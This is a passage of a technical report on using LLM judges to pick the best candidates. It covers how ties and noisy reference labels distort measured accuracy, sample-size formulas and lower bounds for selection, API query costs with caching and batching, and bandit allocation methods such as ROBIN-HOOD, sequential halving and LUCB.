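When candidates tie for first place, the software has to draw one at random. Out of 100 pairs of answers, about 67 tie, and a random draw picks the better answer in about 33 of those. The judge orders the other 33 or so correctly 67.6% of the time, which adds about 23, for a total of about 56 out of 100. This is close to the 55.2% that Landesberg measured. Looking only at the untied pairs would make the judge seem much more useful than it was.

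Breaking ties does not necessarily improve the choice. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy rose by only three percentage points. A finer scale would probably not help much either. In a simulation with fixed noise, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, though rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly removes most ties, but it improved the final choice in only some of Landesberg's tests.

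### Who wrote the reference labels?

Landesberg took the reference labels from an earlier project without saying who or what had produced them. They probably came from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which also used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and answers from the same five systems, including the deliberately bad one. Its labels were scores from GPT-5. If Landesberg reused those labels, the main test measures agreement with another model's scores and doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

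It would also mean that GPT-5 was both the judge and the source of the labels, and 0.27 is a surprisingly low within-prompt correlation between GPT-5 and itself. The judge's scores may instead have come from GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge in the earlier project. Landesberg describes the judge as GPT-5 at temperature zero, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan could not use with GPT-5 but did use with GPT-4.1 nano. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main result. When GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 40 prompts in another of Landesberg's pilots, recovery was 79.8%, too far from 21.0% for the small sample to explain. This doesn't prove a mix-up, but it makes the 21.0% weak evidence about GPT-5 in particular.

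The same caution applies to GPT-5.2's first place among the five judges. If GPT-5 wrote the labels, GPT-5.2 may have done well partly because the two closely related models prefer similar answers and make similar errors.

Landesberg and Narayan's GPT-5 labels were also noisy. Each was a single score at a temperature of 1, so some answers would have come out on top by luck. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every answer would have a within-prompt correlation with the labels of only √0.5, or 0.71, and a recovery of about 71%. The noise has a large effect here because the four answers were so similar, and two of them came from the same model under the same instructions.

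### Tests with firmer labels

Some of Landesberg's smaller tests do not depend on another model's opinion. One used 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, all labelled correct or incorrect. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were close because only 30% of the label variance lay between problems. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of two answers per prompt, the within-prompt correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 49.5%. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, recovery with four answers per prompt was 86.7%. These results support the distinction between overall and within-prompt agreement, but the 21.0% recovery does not generalise to other tasks.

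*Time to REFLECT* tested judges on pairs in which the better option was known in advance. The researchers took records of research agents at work, had a language model insert one flaw into a copy, such as an invented citation or a badly chosen tool, and had two annotators check every pair. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy. The best judges did so for 45.7% of the flaws in reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in final reports.

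These figures look worse than chance because a tie counted as a failure. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 pairs with a flaw in the reasoning. Random choices would have been right about 70 times, so the judge must have given nearly every original and its flawed copy the same score. If every failure was a tie and coin tosses had settled them, the best result on final reports would have been 74%.

Accuracy dropped further when the original had to outscore several flawed versions at once, and this drop was largest for the step-by-step records of the agents' work and smaller for the final reports. A judge that gives one score to a whole record seems to miss local flaws when the record is long. When GPT-5.4 scored the altered step on its own, with the earlier steps as context, it caught 55.7% of the reasoning flaws, up from 37.1%. The researchers knew which step they had changed, but in a real selection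 the judge would have to score every step, which would cost much more.

Research ideas have no such certain labels. *Ideation Arena* collected expert preferences from more than 6,000 comparisons by 105 computer scientists. On overall quality, the 14 judges agreed with these preferences 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, against 50.6% for guessing. Agreement on feasibility was lower, at 54.9% to 64.6%. Both proposals in a pair started from the same set of papers, so recognising easy topics could not help a judge.

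In the simple normal model, agreement on pairs converts into a correlation:

within-prompt correlation = sin(π × (agreement − 0.5))

The judges' agreement on overall quality corresponds to correlations of about 0.29 to 0.65, so their choices would recover roughly 29% to 65% of the gain that the experts' own choices would bring. This conversion is rough. It may underestimate the judges because the experts agreed with one another only 56.8% of the time, and some of the judges' apparent mistakes are probably noise in the labels. It may also overestimate how well they would do on the research group's 200 ideas, because many of the pairs tested were easy. The ratings of the strongest and weakest systems imply that experts would prefer the stronger one about 97% of the time, whereas the 200 ideas would be harder to tell apart if they all came from one source.

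### When the candidates are whole systems

A judge that chooses badly between single answers can still rank whole systems well. Landesberg and Narayan ranked five systems by the plain average of GPT-4.1 nano's scores for their answers to the same 500 to 5,000 prompts, and 90.9% of the pairs of systems came out in the right order. In Landesberg's test of the same judge on single prompts, recovery was 2%. The two tests used different reference models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

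Averaging over many prompts makes a noisy judge more likely to rank two systems correctly. Suppose system A is truly better than system B by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the difference between their scores on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2. A's average score will be higher than B's 54% of the time with one prompt, 84% with 100 prompts and 99.9% with 1,000. Adding prompts works better than repeating a query about the same answer, because each new prompt also brings two new answers, and the judge's biases on different answers partly cancel.

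The leaderboard in *Ideation Arena* shows the same effect with human judges. Individual experts often disagreed, but rankings of the 24 systems based on only half of the experts had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the full ranking includes the same half's votes.

Averaging does not remove a bias that favours one system on prompt after prompt. As the number of prompts grows, the difference between two systems' average scores approaches:

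true difference in average quality + difference in average bias

Given enough prompts with largely independent errors, the judge will rank the two systems correctly unless its bias favours the worse system by at least the true difference in quality. Its biases can be large as long as they are similar for both systems. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, the 95% confidence intervals around the raw average scores never contained the true values, but the order was mostly right.

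The deliberately bad system came closest to breaking this condition. Landesberg and Narayan rescaled the judge's scores to match the labels of an ordinary system. This worked for three of the other systems but overrated the bad one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bad system still came last because it was worse than the others by more than 0.31. A system only 0.1 worse, overrated by the same amount, would have ranked above them however many prompts the researchers used. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched systems.

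## How many queries separate the best options from the rest, and what do they cost?

The number of repeat queries needed depends mostly on how close the candidates' mean scores are. Statisticians have had formulas for this number since 1954. A selection is correct under these formulas if it picks the options with the highest mean scores from the judge, so the formulas don't account for any bias in those means.

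### Two candidates

Suppose the judge's mean score for idea A is D points higher than its mean score for idea B. Single scores vary with a standard deviation of s, and the group queries the judge n times about each idea. Each average then has a variance of s²/n. If the errors are independent, the variances add, so the difference between the two averages has a mean of D and a variance of 2s²/n. The group gets the order wrong when this difference falls below zero. For normally distributed errors,

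chance of the wrong order = Φ(−D√(n/2) ÷ s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Fixing the error rate and solving for n gives

n = 2s²z² ÷ D²

where z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%, 2.326 for 1% and 3.090 for 0.1%.

If s is 0.8 points and D is 0.3, a 5% error rate takes 2 × 0.64 × 2.706 ÷ 0.09 = 38.5 queries, so the group needs 39 about each idea. If the gap is half as large, it needs four times as many. With the same noise, the numbers for other gaps are:

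| Gap between the two means | Queries each, 5% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.3 points | 39 | 77 | 136 |
| 0.15 points | 154 | 308 | 544 |
| 0.05 points | 1,386 | 2,771 | 4,890 |

Extra confidence is cheap compared with telling closer ideas apart. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% takes 3.5 times as many queries, while a gap six times smaller takes 36 times as many. The chance of a large normal error falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z² grows only about as fast as 2 × log(1/error), where log is the natural logarithm. Putting this into the formula gives a total for both ideas of

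total queries ≈ (8s² ÷ D²) × log(1/error)

This is too high at ordinary error rates, giving 170 queries instead of 78 in the example. But it becomes accurate as the error rate shrinks, and Kaufmann and colleagues prove that in this limit no method can do better unless it knows the gap beforehand. If the group knew the size of the gap and only had to find out which idea was ahead, it could stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough and would need about a quarter as many queries on average. This result goes back to Abraham Wald in 1945.

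In practice the group doesn't know s either. *Review on Ranking and Selection* describes Yosef Rinott's two-stage procedure from 1978, which estimates each candidate's variance from a small first round and then calculates how many more observations that candidate needs. After ten queries, the variance estimate is typically off by almost half, and so is n. Rinott's formula allows for this error by using a larger constant than z.

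The noise can also differ greatly between candidates. Saha and colleagues illustrate this with a variance of 0.0001 for scores of an answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and a variance of 10 for an answer about effective leadership. Distinguishing two answers 0.3 points apart with a 5% error rate would take one query about each answer at the first variance and 602 about each at the second.

### Majority votes

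When the judge compares two ideas directly, call a verdict right if it is the one the judge gives more often in the long run, and let p be the chance that a single verdict is right. If the group takes the majority of an odd number n of independent verdicts,

chance that the majority is right = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n verdicts are right.

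For a judge that is right 86% of the time, three votes give 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 94.7%, and five give 97.8%. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, three votes give only 64.8% and 11 give about 75%. It takes 67 votes to pass 95%. A useful approximation is

n ≈ z² × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − ½)²

in which p − ½ plays the same part as the gap between two mean scores. At 52%, the group would need about 1,700 votes.

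These figures apply to one pair of ideas and are too low if p is an average over many pairs. If the judge were always right on half of the pairs and right 72% of the time on the others, its average would be 86%. Three votes would raise that average to only 90%, which is about the improvement that *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured.

### From two candidates to many

In his 1954 paper, Bechhofer showed how to choose the number of observations when there are more than two candidates. The user names the smallest lead worth detecting, d, and the formula has the same form as before:

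n = 2h²s² ÷ d²

The constant h replaces z and grows slowly with the number of candidates, because each additional rival could average higher than the best candidate by chance. With s at 0.8, d at 0.3 and a 5% error rate, n is 39 for two candidates, 84 for ten and about 118 for 50. These numbers are for the worst case, where the best candidate leads by exactly d and all the others tie for second.

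Bechhofer's procedure takes the same number of observations of every candidate. That suited crop trials, where a round of measurements could take a whole season and researchers had to plan it in advance. An LLM judge returns scores within seconds, so the group can use early scores to direct later queries to the candidates that are still hard to tell apart.

For top-m selection, the gap that matters is an idea's distance from the cut. If the group knew exactly where the cut lay, the chance that an idea's average ended up on the wrong side after n queries would be at most e^(−n × gap² ÷ 2s²). An idea therefore needs about (2s² ÷ gap²) × log(1/error) queries. Adding these up over all the ideas gives a measure of how difficult the selection is, which bandit researchers call H:

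H = sum of (s² ÷ gap²) over all candidates

budget ≈ constant × H × log(1/error)

The constant has to allow for not knowing where the cutoff between the best candidates and the rest lies. For two candidates, the constant is 4. The logarithm appears because each further query multiplies the chance of a mistake by roughly the same fraction, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes about the same number of extra queries.

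Suppose s is 1 and the group wants the best ten of 50 ideas. The judge's mean score is 8.0 for eight of them, 7.2 for two, 7.0 for another two and 6.2 for the remaining 38. The four ideas in the middle have gaps of 0.2 and the other 46 have gaps of 1, so

H = 4 × (1 ÷ 0.04) + 46 × (1 ÷ 1) = 146

Four of the 50 ideas account for more than two-thirds of the difficulty. If the group assumed every idea was as hard to place as those four, the sum would be 50 ÷ 0.04 = 1,250, more than eight times as large.

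The saving in queries is similar. To return exactly the right ten ideas 95% of the time, the group would need about 12,000 queries if it used the same number, about 240, on every idea. It could match that accuracy with about 1,700 by using 260 on each of the four close ideas and 14 on each of the others. The group cannot know beforehand which four are close, but it can keep much of the saving by using early scores to identify them.

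H depends on which candidates are compared as well as how many there are. Zhou and colleagues calculated H without the noise term s² for several real comparisons of models and prompts. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judged 154 models, this value was 966. When they removed GPT-4 Turbo from the candidates, it rose to 4,462 because the remaining leaders were closer together. For 205 prompts on school maths problems, it was 107,445.

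Judging by the last number, finding the very best prompt would take nearly as much work as testing everything. If the prompts give the right answer about half the time, s² is 0.25 and H is about 27,000. The theoretical minimum for a 5% error rate would then be about 114,000 tests on randomly drawn problems, compared with 160,720 to run every prompt on every problem. Using the same problems for each prompt should reduce the number of tests needed, because a hard problem lowers all the scores together and has less effect on the differences between them. Repeat queries about single ideas don't get this reduction, because the random errors for two ideas are unrelated.

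### Why no method can do much better

Kaufmann and colleagues prove a minimum number of queries that applies to every method, however it chooses its queries. Their argument compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, idea A belongs in the top ten with a gap of 0.2. In the second, the only difference is that A's mean score is just below that of the eleventh idea. A method with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5% must return the original ten at least 95% of the time in the first case and at most 5% of the time in the second.

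Only A's scores differ between these worlds, so only queries about A can help to tell them apart. With normal noise, each query about A supplies gap² ÷ 2s² units of evidence on average, in the measure that information theorists call Kullback–Leibler divergence. Behaving so differently in the two worlds takes at least log(1 ÷ (2.4 × error)) units. The method therefore needs an average of at least

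(2s² ÷ gap²) × log(1 ÷ (2.4 × error))

queries about A. The same argument works for every other idea, inside or outside the top ten. Adding up the results gives a minimum total of 2H × log(1 ÷ (2.4 × error)), which holds for error rates up to 15%. In the example with 50 ideas, this is 106 queries for each of the four close ideas and about four for each of the others, or 619 in all.

The true requirement is higher than this argument gives. For two candidates it is twice as high, because the argument changes only one candidate's score at a time. Moving both scores towards the middle until they swap order produces an alternative that is harder to tell apart from the actual scores, and this gives the full figure. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) extends this idea to finding the single best of many candidates. Its bound also determines what share of the queries each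 candidate should get.

For top-m selection, Chen, Li and Qiao (2017), in *Nearly Instance Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Top-k Arm Selection*, prove a stronger lower bound on the number of queries and give a method that comes within doubly logarithmic factors of it. Such factors grow very slowly. For example, the natural logarithm of the natural logarithm of a million is about 2.6.

Guarantees for particular methods can be far less precise. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that their top-m method needs fewer than about 292 × H × log(H/error) queries on average, where H leaves out s² and uses scores rescaled from 0 to 1. If the judge scores the 50 ideas from 0 to 10, the gaps of 0.2 and 1 become 0.02 and 0.1, H becomes 14,600, and the guarantee for a 5% error rate is about 54 million queries. They also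 prove a minimum for the hardest cases, with a constant of 1/18,375. For choosing ten of 200 candidates to within 2% of the scale, that minimum is about 88 queries, less than one per candidate. The theory is a good guide to how a budget should grow as gaps shrink, but a group that wants an actual number would do better to simulate its own case.

### When the tenth and eleventh ideas are nearly tied

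H has no upper limit. If two ideas on either side of the cut have means 0.01 points apart and s is 0.8, telling them apart with a 5% error rate takes about 34,600 queries per idea. At a cent per query, the group would pay nearly $700 to avoid losing 0.01 points of quality in one of its ten places.

If two ideas have equal means, no number of queries can separate them. Nor can any method guarantee a 95% chance of finding the better idea within a fixed number of queries, however small its lead. Starting from equal means, such a method would have to choose A 95% of the time after a tiny rise in A's mean, but B 95% of the time if B's mean rose instead. Such small changes barely affect the scores, so they can't change the method's choices that much. That is why Bechhofer's guarantee covers only leads of at least d, a margin known as the indifference zone.

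When several candidates lie within d of the best, this guarantee does not ensure that a procedure returns one of them at the stated rate. *Review on Ranking and Selection* cites counterexamples in which procedures meet the original guarantee but fail to do this. Bechhofer's own procedure does return a candidate within d of the best at the stated rate.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues build the tolerance into the goal. They accept any set in which every candidate's mean is at most ε below that of the m-th best, which is the "approximately correct" part of the phrase "probably approximately correct" (PAC) in their title. In their calculation of difficulty, any gap smaller than ε/2 counts as ε/2:

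H with tolerance = sum of s² ÷ (the larger of gap and ε/2)²

Near-ties then cannot make H grow without limit. Suppose the judge's mean scores for the research group's 200 ideas roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, and s is 0.8. Neighbouring ideas around tenth place would typically be about 0.05 points apart, but chance could easily put the tenth and eleventh closer together. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, this hardly matters:

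| Gap between tenth and eleventh | H, exact top ten | Minimum queries for the exact top ten, 5% error | H, tolerance of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 880 | 3,700 | about 500 |
| 0.02 points | 3,700 | 15,500 | about 500 |
| 0.005 points | 52,000 | 220,000 | about 500 |

About 14 of the 200 ideas would be good enough under this definition, and any ten of them would satisfy the guarantee, so the group could miss four of the true top ten, including the best idea. An idea with a large lead is unlikely to drop out, but a group that cares most about finding one outstanding idea should check for it separately.

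Another way to relax the goal is to accept any ten of the best 20. A near-tie between tenth and eleventh place then no longer matters, because both ideas qualify. *PAC Identification of Many Good Arms in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) studies this version of the problem.

Chick and colleagues add the cost of queries to the expected cost of a poor choice and minimize the total, so the group doesn't need to pick a tolerance or an error rate in advance. Suppose a point of quality is worth $100 to the group, a query costs a cent and s is 0.8. If two ideas differ by 0.3, the wrong choice costs $30, and the total cost is lowest at about 65 queries per idea, with an error rate of 1.6%. If they differ by 0.01, the wrong choice costs $1, and even one query per idea would cost more than it saved, so the group should choose at random. These figures assume that the group knows the gap. If it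 doesn't, it can average the total cost over the gaps it thinks likely.

### What the queries cost

Saha and colleagues' figure of a cent or less per judgment is too low for the strongest current models when they reason at length. Suppose the marking instructions, with a few worked examples, take up 4,000 tokens, an idea takes up 1,000, and the judge writes 1,000, nearly all of them reasoning. Providers charge for reasoning at the output rate, whether or not they show it.

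The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a query with 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 8 cents, half for input and half for output. The same query costs 10 cents at the rates in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, which are $10 and $50. It would cost 2 cents with GPT-6 Sol, for which OpenAI lists rates of $2 and $10 in ChatGPT.

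Prompt caching makes repeat queries cheaper than first ones. The provider temporarily stores its processed copy of a prompt and charges less when the same text comes in again. The judge still writes a new response each time, unlike the gateway in Anand's study, which returned old responses. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. Reading the stored prompt costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, or 2.5% of the input price. Five-minute storage therefore pays for itself the first time the group reuses the prompt, and one-hour storage the second time.

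To benefit, the group should put the marking instructions first and the idea last, since a cache works only for text that matches from the beginning. The 4,000 tokens of instructions are then reusable for all 200 ideas. It should also finish all the queries about one idea before moving to the next, while the whole prompt is still in the cache. For 25 queries about each idea, 5,000 in all, the costs are:

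| Judge | One query at full price | One repeat, prompt in cache | 5,000 queries at full price | 5,000 queries with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.0 cents | 4.1 cents | $400 | $207 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.0 cents | 5.5 cents | $500 | $277 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0 cents | 1.1 cents | $100 | $55 |

With caching, output makes up 97% of the Fable bill, so the cost depends almost entirely on how long the reasoning is. Limiting the judge's output to 500 tokens would nearly halve the cost. Having the judge give only a score, which takes a few tokens, would cut the price of a repeat to about a tenth of a cent, but this saves money only if the scores are as good without the reasoning.

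Both companies also offer batch processing, which returns results later at half the price. OpenAI's fast mode costs twice the standard rate, so a GPT-6 Astra query costs four times as much in fast mode as in a batch. On Anthropic's rate card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, batch mode also halves the price of cache reads. If the same holds for Fable 5.2, the 5,000 queries would cost about $104 with both discounts. However, a batch can take longer than the cache lasts, so the group shouldn't count on getting both discounts in full. Batch processing alone would bring the cost to $200.

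Some interfaces, and much of the software for running open-weight models, can generate several responses from one prompt while processing the input only once. At Fable's prices, 25 responses from one prompt would cost $1.04, almost the same as 25 cached queries. Asking the judge to write 25 scores in a single response would be cheaper, but the scores would not be independent, because the judge sees its earlier scores when writing later ones. The formulas for n would then greatly overstate the group's accuracy.

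At 4.1 cents per query, choosing the best ten of 50 ideas would cost about $490 if every idea got the same number of queries, and about $70 if the queries were concentrated on ideas near the cutoff. For the 200 ideas, even the theoretical minimum number of queries needed to find the exact top ten would cost about $150 if the tenth and eleventh ideas were 0.05 points apart, and $9,000 if they were 0.005 points apart. Having a person read all 200 would cost $1,000.

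A cheaper judge can save money even if its scores are noisier. Since the number of queries grows with s², the cost of separating two ideas is proportional to

price per query × s² ÷ gap²

A cached repeat on GPT-6 Sol costs 27% as much as one on Fable 5.2. If the gaps between ideas' mean scores are the same for both judges, Sol is cheaper as long as its standard deviation is less than 1.9 times Fable's. A group can estimate both standard deviations from about 20 repeats on a few ideas. The comparison is only fair if the two judges' mean scores are equally good guides to quality, which repeats don't measure.

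When the candidates are whole systems, judging may be a small part of the cost, because each new test also requires running the candidate. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, cite costs of up to $2,829 for one evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and about $40,000 for comparing nine models on nine benchmarks. These figures are for single runs, and agents whose results vary need several runs. Separating closely matched candidates also takes many test questions. If two models each answer about half of the questions correctly and their true accuracies differ by one percentage point, picking the better one with a 5% error rate would take about 13,500 independent questions per model. That is more than the roughly 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, one of the larger benchmarks used in the paper.

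## How should a fixed budget be spread over the candidates?

The few ideas close to tenth place need far more queries than the rest, so most of an equally divided budget goes to ideas whose fate is already clear. A better division depends on what the group wants the scores for. If it wants an accurate score for every idea, perhaps to give each author feedback, it should spend most on the ideas whose scores vary most between repeats. If it only wants the best ten, the distance from the cut matters as well, because an uncertain score does no harm when the idea is hopeless. As a rough guide, the number of queries about an idea should be proportional to:

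- its variance, for accurate scores
- its variance ÷ gap², for selection

Suppose idea X's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a mean 4 points below the cut. Idea Y's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a mean 0.2 points from the cut. X should get 16 times as many queries as Y if the goal is to estimate both means equally accurately, but Y should get 25 times as many as X if the goal is to decide which ideas make the cut.

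### Knowing every score equally well

Saha and colleagues set out to minimise the largest error in any candidate's average score. Their method ROBIN assumes that the group already knows each candidate's variance, σ². It always queries the candidate with the largest value of

σ² ÷ number of queries so far

This ratio is the variance of the candidate's current average, so each query goes to the least certain score. By the end the ratios are almost equal, and each candidate has received a share of the budget B in proportion to its variance:

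queries about candidate i = B × σ_i² ÷ sum of all the variances

With K candidates, there is then a chance of at least 1 − δ that every average lies within

√(2 × (sum of the variances ÷ B) × log(2K ÷ δ))

of the judge's long-run mean for that candidate.

Suppose the group has 5,000 queries for its 200 ideas. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points for 180 of the ideas and 2 points for the other 20. ROBIN makes 10 queries about each steady idea and 160 about each noisy one, which gives every average a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Equal allocation makes 25 queries about each idea and leaves the noisy averages with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It would need 32,000 queries, 6.4 times as many, to bring them down to 0.16. This ratio is the largest variance divided by the average variance, so ROBIN saves no queries when all the variances are the same.

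In practice the group has to estimate the variances. ROBIN-HOOD, the version for this case, starts by making the same number of queries about every candidate. It then follows ROBIN's rule, but replaces each variance with an upper bound:

upper bound = estimated variance ÷ (1 − √(4 × log(4KB ÷ δ) ÷ n))

where n is the number of queries about that candidate so far. The upper bound protects candidates whose variance looks small by luck. After the warm-up that the theorem requires, 16 × log(4KB ÷ δ) queries per candidate, the bound is very likely to lie between one and three times the true variance. Each candidate then gets at least a third of its ideal share.

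Saha and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers from HelpSteer2. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, rated each answer from 0 to 4 on four qualities, such as correctness. The largest errors, averaged over the eight combinations of model and quality, were:

| Allocation | 50,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| ROBIN-HOOD | 0.32 | 0.25 |
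| ROBIN, with known variances | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The paper concludes that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many queries as equal allocation. This is roughly right for a budget of 50,000 queries, with which ROBIN-HOOD had a smaller error than equal allocation with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations and a larger one in the other four. The error under equal allocation is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget, so equal allocation would need about 91,000 queries to match ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000, and about 148,000 to match it with 100,000. ROBIN-HOOD therefore uses about 45% fewer queries at the smaller budget and about a third fewer at the larger one.

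The theorem does not cover this experiment. It requires a warm-up of about 385 queries per pair, or 385,000 in all, which is several times the whole budget, but the run used about 20 per pair. After 20 queries the formula for the upper bound gives a negative variance, so the run must have used a different version. Saha and colleagues also tuned δ on the same experiments. With a less suitable δ and a warm-up of about 11 queries per pair, the error stopped falling, and by 50,000 queries it was no lower than under equal allocation.

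A likely cause is the whole-number ratings. If all the warm-up ratings of an answer are the same, its estimated variance and the upper bound on that variance are both zero, so ROBIN-HOOD never queries it again. Suppose 25 of the judge's 30 ratings of an answer are the same and the other five are two points higher. Eleven random draws miss all five higher ratings 13% of the time, and the average then stays 0.33 points too low however large the budget.

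The judge in this experiment was also simulated. Each model had rated every answer 30 times, and each "query" drew one of those ratings at random. This is a reasonable way to compare allocation rules, but it exaggerates the differences in variance that ROBIN uses. A variance estimated from 30 ratings is typically off by about a quarter, so the differences between answers are partly due to chance.

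### Halving the field

ROBIN would be a poor way to choose ten ideas. In the example above, it uses 3,200 of the 5,000 queries on the 20 noisy ideas, even if all 20 are hopeless. Selection methods stop querying a candidate once its place is fairly clear.

Sequential halving, from *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013), is the simplest method to run. The group splits its budget equally between rounds. In each round it queries the remaining candidates equally often, then drops the half with the lower averages. The method was designed to find the single best candidate, but the group can stop when m remain.

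Suppose the group wants the best two of eight ideas and can afford 48 queries. The judge's long-run means, which the group doesn't know, are 8.0 for A, 7.6 for B, 7.3 for C, 7.0 for D, 6.5 for E, 6.0 for F, 5.5 for G and 5.0 for H. Going from eight to four to two takes two rounds of 24 queries each. The scores might be:

| Idea | Round 1 scores | Average | Round 2 scores | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
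| A | 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 8, 8, 9, 8, 7, 8 | 8.00 |
| B | 8, 7, 7 | 7.33 | 8, 7, 8, 8, 7, 8 | 7.56 |
| C | 8, 8, 7 | 7.67 | 7, 7, 8, 7, 7, 7 | 7.33 |
| D | 7, 6, 7 | 6.67 | dropped | |
| E | 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6.56 |
| F | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | dropped | |
| G | 5, 6, 6 | 5.67 | dropped | |
| H | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | dropped | |

The group correctly returns A and B, though after the first round it would have chosen A and C. It dropped D and kept E even though D has the higher mean, but this did not affect the result because neither belongs in the top two. Dropping B would have made the final answer wrong, because a dropped idea cannot return.

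With only eight ideas, the gain over equal allocation is modest. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, B's average beats C's 79% of the time after nine queries each and 74% of the time after six. The gain is larger with more ideas. With 5,000 queries for 200 ideas, the group could cut the list to 100, then 50, then 25, before choosing ten. Those last 25 ideas would get about 93 queries each, compared with 25 under equal allocation.

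Bubeck and colleagues designed a method for top-m selection. After each phase, it removes the candidate whose average is furthest from the current cut, accepting it if it is above the cut and rejecting it if it is below. With eight candidates and 48 queries, the first candidate removed has had three queries and the last two have had ten each. In their experiments, a method that only rejected candidates performed badly when m was more than one, probably because it kept querying candidates that were certain to be chosen.

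How quickly to narrow the field depends on how many candidates are close to the cutoff. *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms* (Shahrampour and Tarokh, 2017) presents a method that makes this speed adjustable. With a suitable setting, it outperformed existing methods in simulations, but the group would have to guess the setting before seeing any scores.

Halving also requires a fixed budget from the start. A group that might have to stop early can use the variant that *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes. This variant completes one run with as few queries as possible, then repeats the whole run until the budget runs out, averaging in all earlier scores each time.

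### Querying the two ideas that matter most

Halving gives the group an answer but no measure of how far to trust it. LUCB, short for lower and upper confidence bounds, works towards a chosen error rate instead. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues introduced it in 2012. After a few queries about each candidate, the group repeats these steps:

1. Put the m candidates with the highest averages in the top group.
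2. Calculate an interval around each average that is very likely to contain the judge's mean for that candidate.
3. Find the candidate in the top group with the lowest lower limit and the candidate outside it with the highest upper limit.
4. Stop if that lower limit is above that upper limit. Otherwise query both candidates once and start again.

In the eight-idea example, LUCB can start from the first three scores of each idea. Each interval is the average plus or minus 3.6 ÷ √n, a plausible width for a 5% error rate when single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. The top group is A and C. C has the lowest lower limit in that group, at 5.59, and B has the highest upper limit outside it, at 9.41, so the next two queries go to B and C, which are on either side of the true cut.

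If B scores 8 and C scores 7, both now average 7.50. B's upper limit falls to 9.30, which is still the highest outside the top group. After B gets two more scores of about 7.5, its upper limit falls to 8.97. E has only three scores and an upper limit of 9.08, so it gets the next query. LUCB therefore returns to neglected ideas, which halving never does.

LUCB stops when the intervals for B and C no longer overlap. Their means are 0.3 points apart, so each interval must shrink to 0.15 points on either side of its mean, which takes 576 queries per idea. The other six ideas need only 136 queries in total, which brings the overall total to about 1,290. Equal allocation with the same stopping rule would need 4,608. Both totals are far above the 48 queries in the halving example because this stopping rule requires establishing that the answer is right, while halving only has to return an answer.

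The formula for the interval strongly affects how many queries are needed. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023) gives a standard half-width of √(log(Lt⁴ ÷ δ) ÷ n), where L is a constant and t is the number of steps so far. The t⁴ makes the interval wide enough to check after every step without breaking the guarantee. But such formulas allow for any scores between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation can be as high as 0.5, or five points on a ten-point scale. For a judge with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, this interval requires about 39 times as many queries as one based on the actual variance.

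*The Simulator* (2017) presents another refinement, LUCB++. Its confidence intervals for candidates outside the top m allow for errors among only m rivals instead of all K candidates. When choosing ten of 200 candidates with a 5% error rate, this reduces the main logarithmic factor from log(200 ÷ 0.05) to log(10 ÷ 0.05), saving up to about a third of the queries about the other 190.

LUCB is also slow, because each pair of queries depends on the results of the last. The example would take more than 600 steps, or about three and a half hours at 20 seconds per step. Halving needs only a few rounds and can send each round as a batch at half price. A sensible compromise is to run LUCB with 10 or 20 repeats per step.

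### Choosing comparisons near the cut

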